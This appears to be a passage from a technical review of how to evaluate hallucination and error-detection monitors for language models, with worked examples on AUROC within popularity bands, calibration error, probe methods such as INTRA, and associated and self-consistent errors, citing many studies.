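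### Does the signal itself depend on exposure?

A linear probe can only find information that lies along a direction in the hidden states. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that one kind of linear structure depends on how often facts appear in training.

They studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", many layers of computation lead from the hidden state at the name to the final state that produces "trumpet". For some relations, a single linear formula can approximate all of this:

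final state ≈ W × subject state + b

The same W and b should also map Cat Stevens to the guitar. The researchers fitted the formula to eight examples of each relation, then tested whether they could use it to edit a subject's hidden state and change the model's answer, for example to make it say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if these edits worked more than 90% of the time.

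Success correlated more strongly with how often, on average, a relation's subjects and objects occurred together in training (0.82) than with how often the subjects occurred (0.66). Relations were consistently linear once the average passed about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training.

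Most rare entities are far below these numbers, so a monitor that relied on the same linear structure would lose its signal for them.

That conclusion is doubtful because the thresholds apply to the average of a whole relation, not to single facts. A formula that works for France and Paris might also work for a small country that the training text rarely mentions, and the study doesn't separate rare subjects within a relation from common ones.

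Models can also recall facts without this structure. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars when given five examples, even though stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average and the edits worked just 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues don't know how the model does this.

Detecting that an answer is probably wrong is also easier than working out the right one, as the formula must. The signal that an answer is wrong could be linear even if the fact isn't. Linear probes for familiarity show that this is possible, since they separate famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces were right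 only 62% to 75% of the time. The survey warns that it would be naive to conclude from this that the model represents the board non-linearly.

The co-occurrence thresholds are therefore a reason to suspect that monitors get worse on rare entities, but not evidence that they do.

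## Testing a monitor separately on rare and common entities

To find out whether a monitor gets worse on rare entities, researchers have to score it on rare and common entities separately, because a monitor that detects only rarity can still get a good overall score.

### A high score without any skill

Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions about common entities but 200 of 1,000 about rare ones. A monitor gives every answer about a common entity the same low risk score and every answer about a rare entity the same high one. We compute its AUROC by pairing each of the 900 wrong answers with each of the 1,100 right ones.

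| Wrong answer is about | Right answer is about | Pairs | Monitor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rare entity | a common entity | 720,000 | correct |
| a rare entity | a rare entity | 160,000 | tie |
| a common entity | a common entity | 90,000 | tie |
| a common entity | a rare entity | 20,000 | incorrect |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (720,000 + 125,000) ÷ 990,000, or 0.85. Within either band every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The smaller example, with 200 questions, reached 0.77 in the same way. The gap in accuracy is wider here, so a monitor with no skill within either band scores at the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published studies.

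Suppose this monitor still ranks every rare entity above every common one, but also gains some real skill within each band, with an AUROC of 0.70. Its overall AUROC rises only from 0.85 to 0.90, because just a quarter of the pairs come from the same band.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found the same problem in a simulation based on difficulty instead of rarity. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty between 0 and 1, and generated ten answers to each. Each answer's chance of being right was 1 minus the question's difficulty. A confidence score equal to that chance doesn't depend on the answer itself, but it reached an AUROC of 0.83 and was almost perfectly calibrated.

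They also tested real monitors on 11 language models. One monitor, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on PopQA, where the subjects range from famous to obscure, but only 0.68 on SciQ, a set of science questions. A probe that reads the end of the answer scored 0.88 on PopQA and 0.75 on SciQ. So on PopQA, a monitor can come close to the best score without using the answer. The mix of famous and obscure subjects probably helps, because it makes some questions much easier than others.

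### Equal detection, unequal safety

A monitor can also work equally well in both bands and still leave users with far more errors in one of them. For example, it might catch 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flag 10% of right ones, whether the entity is common or rare.

| | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 810 of 900 | 180 of 200 |
| Wrong answers passed | 20 of 100 | 160 of 800 |
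| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 2.4% | 47% |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 47% | 97% |

Users can mostly trust an answer that passes the monitor if they asked about a common entity, but almost half of the passing answers about rare entities are wrong.

The reason is easiest to see with odds:

odds of an error after passing = odds before × (share of wrong answers passed ÷ share of right answers passed)

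The fraction in brackets is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22, in both bands. The odds of an error start at 1 to 9 for common entities and 4 to 1 for rare ones. Multiplying the odds for rare entities by 0.22 gives about 0.9 to 1.

For an answer it passes about a rare entity to be as safe as one about a common entity, the monitor would have to catch 99.4% of the errors about rare entities without flagging more right answers. Few monitors come close to this. An operator can instead set a stricter cut-off for rare entities, which withholds more right answers, or send all questions about them to a search engine.

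A test report should therefore give the share of passed answers that are wrong in each band, as well as the AUROC.

### Splitting by entity and adding a baseline

The training and test sets shouldn't share any entities, because a probe could memorise names. One fact can also reveal another about the same subject, as Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. For example, a date of birth reveals a person's age.

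Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, also used different question templates in the training and test sets, because a probe could otherwise learn, for example, that the model is usually wrong about who someone's father was. They gave the two sets a similar mix of popular and obscure entities.

The next step is to sort the test questions into popularity bands and calculate the monitor's AUROC in each. The same table should include a baseline that uses only popularity, such as a logistic regression that predicts errors from the logarithm of page views. This baseline is useful even within a band, because popularity still varies there. A band of 0 to 100 page views contains some subjects that almost nobody looks up and others with a small following. If the monitor can't beat the baseline within a band, the hidden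 states it reads may be adding nothing.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, list several shortcuts besides popularity that a detector can learn from the question alone. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the detector can predict hallucinations by recognising the subject. If some questions have two possible answers, a guess is right at least half the time, so the detector can score well by recognising the format. Incomplete answer keys also create shortcuts. One key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as hallucinations.

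Seo and colleagues propose to subtract all of these shortcuts at once:

contribution of the model's own state ≈ score of the full detector − score from question information alone

Subtracting a baseline score from a monitor's score can understate the monitor's skill. In the example with 2,000 questions, the monitor with some real skill scored 0.90 overall, only 0.05 more than rarity alone, but within each band it scored 0.20 better than guessing. Scores within bands are therefore a better guide when the tester can measure the shortcut, as with popularity, while subtraction is more useful when nobody has identified the shortcut.

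An even stricter test compares several answers to the same question, which keeps exposure, difficulty and wording the same. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. They measured how much more a monitor's confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. A score of 0 means the confidence didn't depend on meaning.

On PopQA, P(IK) necessarily scored 0.00 because it is calculated without the answer. The probe at the end of the answer scored 0.10. The highest score, 0.25, came from asking the model whether its answer is true and using the probability of the word "True". These scores don't show whether confidence moves in the right direction. A tester who has graded the answers can check this by calculating the AUROC among the answers to each question.

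### Recalibrating each band

A monitor's confidence can be right on average over all the questions and badly wrong in every band. In the 2,000-question example, the model is right 55% of the time, so a monitor that gives every answer 55% confidence is perfectly calibrated over the full set. But its confidence is 35 percentage points too low for common entities and 35 points too high for rare ones.

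The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

The flat monitor's ECE is 0 over all 2,000 answers but 0.35 within each band. Recalibrating each band separately would change its confidence to 90% for common entities and 20% for rare ones, reducing ECE to 0 in both bands.

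Recalibrating by band gives users a more accurate estimate of the risk. It also turns the flat monitor into the rarity monitor from the first example, so its overall AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.85 while its AUROC within each band stays at 0.50. Anyone who recalibrates by band should therefore not present the rise as better error detection.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) show how much popularity can help with calibration. They asked six models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability of its answer's tokens.

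The models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 0.765. It fell to 0.254 when the researchers took into account the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer and how often the two occur together in Wikipedia. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. The measure of how well confidence matched correctness improved much less, from 77% to 84%, so much of the benefit probably came from lowering confidence that was generally too high.

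These signals use the answer the model gave, so they are available for new questions before anyone has looked up the right answer. They are also a harder baseline to beat than the subject's page views. Even among wrong answers about films and songs, the models were generally more confident when the answer often occurred with the subject. Two answers about equally obscure films can therefore get different confidence scores only because one names a more familiar director.

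### Good ranking with poor calibration

The comparison by Xia and colleagues shows how much ranking and calibration can differ on real questions. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

| Method | PopQA AUROC | PopQA ECE | SciQ AUROC | SciQ ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Boosted probability | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Sequence probability | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
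| Sequence probability, rescaled | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Attention score | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

Boosted probability is a variant of sequence probability that gives special treatment to tokens that dominate the model's prediction. On PopQA, it is second best at ranking and second worst at calibration. The attention score, which is based on how strongly tokens draw on each other, is best at calibration and worst at ranking. A tester who reported only one of these measures could recommend either method, depending on the measure.

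Sequence probability ranks answers better on PopQA than on SciQ, but its calibration error is almost five times as large on PopQA. The models were far less accurate on PopQA, by nearly 50 percentage points in some cases, and their confidence evidently didn't fall enough to match.

The rescaled version uses Platt scaling, which learns one multiplier and one offset from training questions and applies them to every score. This can't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. ECE improved from 0.39 to 0.28 on PopQA but got slightly worse on SciQ. A single correction for both question sets would produce this pattern, since it would lower confidence too little on the hard set and too much on the easy one. A correction shared by rare and common entities would have the same weakness.

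None of these results is broken down by subject popularity, so the high AUROCs on PopQA don't show that the methods detect errors about rare entities. The calibration results are more worrying for a niche domain, because an operator who tuned a confidence threshold on easy science questions and then applied it to questions about obscure people would let through many more errors than expected.

### Overconfidence about unfamiliar cultures

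Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different kind of unfamiliar topic. Their dataset, *MSQA*, has 1,064 questions in 11 languages about local history, customs, beliefs and expressions. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources instead of translating them from English. The researchers asked the models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The expected calibration error was 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's calibration as reasonable, but it is reasonable only compared with the others, since its average gap of 34 points is almost as bad as the flat monitor's 35-point gap within each band.

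The way the researchers chose the questions probably makes the models look more overconfident than they would be on typical questions about local culture. The researchers tested candidate questions on three models, reviewed those that a model answered correctly in more than three of five attempts, and revised, replaced or reclassified some of them. The final set therefore includes more questions that a model answers confidently but incorrectly.

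The calibration test may also have been harder than the main one. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 68% of answers right. At that accuracy, its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 32 points, so overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE of 39. Either the model was less accurate in the calibration test, or it was underconfident about some answers.

The study shows that a user can't take a stated 95% at face value on topics like these, even from a model that was recent in mid-2026. It doesn't show that calibration gets worse as exposure falls, because the results cover the whole question set and there is no matching set of familiar questions. It also doesn't measure ranking, so stated confidence might still be lower, on average, for wrong answers than for right ones, even if almost all of it is above 90%.

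### Counting the right answers

A separate score for rare entities is only as precise as the smaller group of answers allows, and for rare entities this is usually the right ones. A common approximation for the standard error of an AUROC, A, with w wrong answers and r right ones, is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(A ÷ (2 − A) − A²) + (r − 1)(2A² ÷ (1 + A) − A²)] ÷ (w × r)

The table shows what this gives when the AUROC is 0.8.

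| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 995 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.02 |

With 100 rare questions and 5 right answers, a measured AUROC of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.95, which is too wide to distinguish a poor monitor from an excellent one. As the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed, an operator would lose far more correct answers with a monitor at the bottom of that range than with one at the top.

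Adding 900 wrong answers to a test set with only 5 right ones hardly helps, because the result still depends on how the monitor ranks those 5. If a model gets 5% of rare questions right, it takes about 1,000 questions to collect 50 right answers. Testers can collect them faster by choosing questions the model is more likely to answer correctly, but the error rate on those questions will be lower than on rare questions in general, so they need a separate random sample to estimate the share of passed answers that are wrong.

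The formula treats every answer as independent. If the test has several questions about each drug or court case, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula's estimate. The bootstrap can allow for this by building thousands of new test sets from entities drawn at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the AUROC for each. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. The bootstrap can't make up for a sample with only 5 right answers, though.

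Testing several bands also makes a false positive more likely. If two monitors are equally good, a test at the usual 5% significance level still has a 5% chance of finding a difference between them. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one finds a difference is 23%, so the tester should correct for the number of comparisons.

### INTRA on five popularity groups

The most direct test of monitors by entity popularity comes from Vazhentsev and colleagues, who built a probe called INTRA and compared it with other methods in five popularity groups. Each method had to judge whether a short factual claim was true without looking anything up.

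The claims come from Llama 3.1 8B's graded answers to questions from PopQA. A larger model rewrote each question and answer as a statement, such as "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis." INTRA reads the hidden states that a model computes for each statement and scores the statement in three steps.

The first step combines the hidden states of all the tokens in the claim, separately for each layer:

claim state = Σ αᵢ × hᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(θ · hᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(θ · hₖ)

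Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i, and θ is a list of learned numbers that determines each token's weight. If there are only two tokens, and θ · h is 2 for one and 0 for the other, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The probe can therefore learn to give more weight to the most informative tokens, whereas the simplest probes use only the last token.

In the second step, a linear classifier like the one in a logistic probe turns each layer's claim state into a probability that the claim is true:

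pₗ = σ(W · claim state of layer l)

The third step combines the layers:

INTRA = Σ βₗ × q(pₗ) + b

The function q puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale, and the weights βₗ determine how much each layer counts. For Llama, the sum covers layers 11 to 22 of 32. The researchers fit θ and W on one part of the training data, then fit the β weights and b on another.

They ran the test with three small open models. The table gives the AUROC over all the PopQA test claims.

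| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.840 |
| Sheeps | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.849 |
| Sequence probability | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.715 |
| Perplexity | 0.733 | 0.727 | 0.722 |
| Stated verdict | 0.728 | 0.640 | 0.630 |

Sheeps, an earlier probe that also weights the tokens, does slightly better than INTRA on two of the three models. Perplexity is similar to sequence probability but adjusts for the length of the claim. For the stated verdict, the model writes a short explanation and then "TRUE" or "FALSE". With only two possible outputs, this method produces many ties, which limits its AUROC.

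When the researchers divided the claims into five groups by entity popularity, INTRA performed best in every group. Sequence probability performed better as popularity rose, but both it and perplexity failed on the rarest entities. This may be because both scores include the probability of the entity's name, and an obscure name is an unlikely string of tokens whether the claim about it is true or false.

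The researchers also write that the stated verdict is strongest for the rarest group, with popularity from 0 to 100, and that its advantage fades as popularity grows. It was probably the best method other than INTRA on the rarest entities. They identify INTRA as the top method in the caption of their plot, and their bootstrap tests, with 2,000 resamples and a correction for multiple comparisons, found a significant gain for INTRA in every group.

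This is good evidence that a trained probe can beat token probabilities on rare entities. Popularity varies much less within a group than over the whole set, so INTRA's lead is unlikely to come only from separating famous subjects from obscure ones. Although INTRA led in every group, it may have been less accurate in some than in others, or too inaccurate to rely on.

INTRA also had an advantage over the untrained methods because it trained on other PopQA claims. The advantage disappeared on WildHallucinations, a set of claims about subjects that users ask about but Wikipedia doesn't cover. INTRA's AUROC with Llama was 0.735, compared with 0.738 for the stated verdict and 0.700 for sequence probability. A company that applied a PopQA-trained probe to its own obscure products should expect results closer to those on WildHallucinations.

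The PopQA scores seem to depend partly on cues other than the model's knowledge of the fact. All the claims came from Llama's answers, yet the probes on Ministral and Phi-4-mini detected errors almost as well as the probes on Llama itself. Ji and colleagues found the same when they predicted Llama 2's errors from Mistral's hidden states.

A version of INTRA limited to Llama's earliest layers, 0 to 8, still scored 0.849 on PopQA. On a set of claims about companies, the same restriction cut its score from 0.930 to 0.654. The early layers are probably enough to detect the type of claim or how familiar the name is, and these seem to account for much of the PopQA score. A popularity-only baseline would have shown how much of that score popularity alone can explain.

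INTRA was tested on rewritten claims rather than on answers as a model generated them. Its input left out the original question, and the researchers filtered out claims that were too vague to check. In live use, the monitor would also have to handle refusals, partial answers and long replies that contain several claims. Its speed would help, since on Ministral it took 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.25 seconds for a stated verdict and 0.95 seconds for a verdict with a web search.

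### Do better models make errors harder to detect?

Hron and colleagues trained models from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object, so that they would know exactly what each model had seen. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. An answer counted as a hallucination if it didn't match any object listed for that subject and relation.

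Every fact appeared once in each pass through the data, and the models needed 20 or more passes to learn most of them. The largest model, trained for longest on 1% of the database, made errors on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Always choosing the most likely token cut this to about 1.5%. Every model had an error rate of at least 50% on facts it hadn't seen.

The researchers then trained detectors on the models' answers. Some detectors were a single new layer on top of the frozen model, and others were full copies of the model with all their parameters retrained. The full copies did better when tested on facts that the language model had seen in training but the detectors hadn't. In early trials, detectors that ran before the model answered were less accurate than those that ran afterwards.

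One study concluded that hallucinations become harder to detect as models get larger. It measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), where precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. PR-AUC was lowest for the largest models, which also made the fewest errors.

PR-AUC depends on how often the model hallucinates, although Hron and colleagues state that it doesn't. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of answers that are wrong, so its PR-AUC is about the same as the error rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, 89% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are wrong, 30% of its flags are correct, even though the detector is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

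Comparing PR-AUC across datasets can be misleading, as results from Vazhentsev and colleagues show. With Llama, an attention-based method had an AUROC of 0.497 on PopQA, no better than guessing, and a PR-AUC of 0.751. On WildHallucinations, its AUROC rose to 0.586 but its PR-AUC fell to 0.229. A PR-AUC that looks low can also be well above chance. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports a PR-AUC of 0.362 for finding the first token of a hallucination, compared with the 0.024 expected from guessing.

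At least part of the decline that Hron and colleagues found could therefore come from the lower error rates of larger models. AUROC would be a better test of whether the remaining errors are harder to separate from right answers. Their result still matters in practice, because a larger share of a monitor's warnings will be false alarms as the model improves. An operator who switches to a better model should test the monitor again.

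The study doesn't compare rare entities with common ones, because each fact appeared equally often. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) comes closer by testing whether the popularity of a PopQA subject could predict which hallucinations were hardest to detect, a group that includes wrong answers that models repeat consistently. The AUROC was 0.41, so popularity didn't explain why they were hard to detect. The test was small and correlational, but it counts against the idea that a monitor's worst misses are mainly about obscure subjects.

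Popular subjects also produce some errors that are hard for a monitor to detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), associated hallucinations, which draw on something the model has learned about the subject, made up 1% of Llama 3 8B's answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of its answers about the most popular.

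## Diagnosing wrong answers that look like recall

A model that has learned a lot about a subject can still answer a question wrongly by giving another fact it associates with that subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports that monitors are much worse at catching these errors than at catching guesses about unfamiliar people. Most of these errors concern famous people, which challenges the idea that monitors fail mainly on rare entities.

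### Obama was not born in Chicago

Barack Obama and Chicago appear together in many documents, because he lived, taught and began his political career there. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly. The same association gives the wrong answer for "Barack Obama was born in the city of", because he was born in Honolulu. The paper gives Obama having studied in Chicago as its example of a correct completion, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

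Naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace is an associated hallucination. If a model has learned almost nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, the error is an unassociated hallucination.

The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama got 3,506 right, or 29%. They sorted its 8,787 errors in three steps:

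1. Record the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens at the end of the prompt.
2. Block the model's attention from the end of the prompt to the person's name, and record the probabilities again.
3. Measure how much they changed. If the change is larger than the average for correct answers, count the error as associated. Otherwise, count it as unassociated.

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

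JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m), where m = (p + q) ÷ 2

Here p and q are a token's probabilities before and after blocking. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and never exceeds 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If blocking reverses them, the divergence is 0.28. If it changes them to 75% and 25%, the divergence is 0.003.

The test labelled 1,406 of Llama's errors (16%) as associated and 7,381 as unassociated. The cut-off is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and some of those must fall below it. The associated group therefore contains only the errors that depend most on the name, and the unassociated group probably includes some that draw on a moderate amount of knowledge.

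### Hidden states during recall

The researchers then compared Llama's hidden states for the three kinds of answer.

| | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the hidden state at the name (layers 10–15, correct = 1) | 1 | about 1 | about 0.95 |
| Information passed from the name to the end of the prompt | strong | strong | weak |
| Similarity between final-token states at layer 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

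The last row gives the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of prompts in the same group, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. In early layers it is about 0.9 for all three groups. In later layers, information about each person reaches the end of the prompt and the states become less similar. For unassociated errors, little of this information arrives, so the states still mostly reflect the prompts' shared wording. In a plot of these states, the unassociated errors form their own cluster, while the associated errors overlap with the correct answers.

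The result in the second row was almost guaranteed because the researchers had sorted the errors by blocking the same path. The result in the third row is also partly a consequence of this sorting. Corrupting the hidden states at the name itself provides better evidence. This changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors. The result in the first row also depends less on the sorting, but the difference is only about 5%.

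### Catching one kind of error and missing the other

The researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
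| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Token probability is no better than guessing at telling associated errors from correct answers, because the model gives both about the same probability. The best probe scores 0.69, about the level at which the operator in the simulation by Yona and colleagues lost half of the correct answers.

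The mix of errors changes greatly with popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Llama's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Associated share of all errors | 1% | 29% |

The last row is the associated errors divided by all errors, 1 ÷ 95 for the least popular subjects and 14 ÷ 48 for the most popular. If the last-token AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.69 held at every level of popularity, the combined score would be about 0.93 for the least popular subjects and 0.86 for the most popular, so a monitor would be better at detecting errors about rare people than about popular ones.

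### Recognising a stranger isn't checking an answer

The AUROCs probably don't hold at every level of popularity. Page views alone score 0.87 on unassociated errors, even though they don't measure whether an answer is right, because most of the correct answers are about popular people and most of the unassociated errors are about obscure ones. A probe could also score well by detecting unfamiliar names, like the rarity monitor in the earlier example.

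The probe's 0.06 advantage over page views could come from an ability to detect errors. The probe could also just measure familiarity better, since page views are a very poor guide to the model's exposure to rare entities.

The study doesn't test whether the probe can find the few correct answers about the least popular people. Only 5% of answers in that group were right, compared with 29% overall. If the middle group was no more accurate than the most popular one, fewer than a tenth of all correct answers came from the least popular group. A test set of 200 correct answers would then include fewer than 20 from that group on average, and the study doesn't report a separate score for them.

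The study gives good evidence that a monitor can miss many errors about famous people, but not that a monitor works well within a niche field. It covers only four kinds of fact about people, in two small models that hadn't been trained as assistants and so were unlikely to refuse. If an assistant declined most questions about obscure people, associated errors would make up a larger share of the answers it does give.

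### The same wrong answer every time

Another way to sort errors is to ask the model the same question several times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's most likely answer. They compared these errors with those where the sampled answers varied. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

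| Signal | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check the answer | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on repeated errors. The probe's drop is more informative because the probe uses the hidden state for a single answer.

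Across Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, varying errors became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors, which are the hardest to detect, may therefore make up a growing share of a model's errors as it improves.

A second model helps because different models rarely repeat the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. But some of the benefit probably comes from using a model that knows more. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836–0.845, while adding a model with at least 70 billion parameters raised it to 0.869–0.879. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the best combination did not use the original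 model's hidden states.

Repeated errors may also leave traces that a probe on one layer misses. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, distinguish "confused" hallucinations, in which the model's internal reasoning is unstable, from "stubborn" ones, in which the layers converge on an answer too early. Their detector, which uses both patterns, beat other internal methods on four test sets, including PopQA.

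Repeated errors don't seem to be mostly associated errors about famous subjects. *The Detectability Gap* sampled three answers to each question from four models and found that popularity didn't explain which errors repeated. Popularity had an AUROC of 0.41. If the test treated higher popularity as a sign of repetition, repeated errors were slightly more common for obscure subjects.

The main result was partly circular. The researchers had sorted errors by how well the answers agreed, so a detector based on agreement was bound to do worse on repeated errors. When they instead measured how much the wording or meaning of the full responses varied, repeated errors were still harder to detect for every model and dataset. The gap was 0.13 to 0.29 for wording and 0.08 to 0.26 for meaning. In a stricter check on one model, they sorted the errors using one set of answers and scored the detector on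 another. The gap for meaning fell to 0.02 on PopQA, though this check used only 50 questions per dataset.

Some of the "repeated errors" aren't false statements. When the researchers asked Llama about the religion of St George's Cathedral, it replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and it couldn't tell which one they meant. The study counted these replies as a repeated hallucination.

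Whether an error repeats also depends on the model, so an operator can't assume that errors that vary in one model will vary in another. When asked for Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, one model answered *Bleak House* three times and another gave three different wrong answers. Of 347 questions that both models got wrong, 181 produced repeated errors in the first model and varying errors in the second, while 17 did the reverse.

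### Guessing from a name or a type of question

In one of the repeated errors in the same study, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a Japanese footballer, plays baseball. The model probably had little information about Noto, but his name is Japanese, the question was about a sport, and baseball is very popular in Japan. These clues would be enough to produce the same confident error each time, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

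The question alone can have the same effect. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) suggests that models asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes settle on a common answer, such as "politician", and repeat it confidently. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were asked about 115 rare subjects, and about 30% of their answers were both confident and consistent. That figure includes correct answers, so it doesn't show how common these errors are.

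Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied guesses based on names, using 20,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the associated attribute. Otherwise, the attribute was random. As ρ rose, small models trained on this data became much harder to monitor, whether by token probabilities, attention scores or probes. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

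When ρ = 0.9, for example, someone who guesses a new person's employer from the surname will be right at least nine times out of ten, so the model should be confident in that guess. Nothing in the model can depend on which new people are the exceptions, just as nothing in it can depend on a birthday missing from its training data.

Wang and colleagues also looked for this problem in existing models, using questions from SimpleQA. They measured the link between the entities in a question and those in the model's answer as:

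J = Wikipedia articles that mention both ÷ articles that mention either

As J rose, GPT-5 and other models became more confident and consistent. For two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector became less accurate, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest-J group. More correct answers could partly explain the rise in confidence, but they don't so easily explain the drop in detector accuracy.

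J measures how much the sets of articles mentioning two entities overlap, regardless of how famous the entities are. If an obscure painter appears in four articles and a village in five, with three in common, then six articles mention at least one of them and their score is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. Two entities that each appear in 10,000 articles and share 500 score only 0.03. Two rare entities can therefore have a strong misleading association, for example if most pages about the painter mention the village where he died but few mention where he was born.

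Models also guess more on some types of question than on others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. A model answered Scorpius when asked which constellation the invented star Bolo-03459 belongs to. Another answer placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States.

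Models guessed more often, rather than refusing, when a single linear formula approximated the relation well. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that the formula makes it easy to produce a plausible answer for any subject, even one that doesn't exist. They haven't tested this directly, and another possible reason is that some relations have only a few common answers. Either way, results from testing refusals on one type of question may not apply to another. A model that refuses to name an unknown company's chief executive might still guess which country the company is in.

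### Famous names and competing facts

If models simply preferred famous names, a user could distrust the more famous of two plausible answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tested for this preference by changing only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In its "trap" version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one.

For the trap version, the study reports a correlation of about −0.86 between being right and choosing a popular option, averaged over 22 models on one of its datasets. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because the right answer in this version is always the least popular option, so every wrong choice is automatically a more popular one.

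| Accuracy | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
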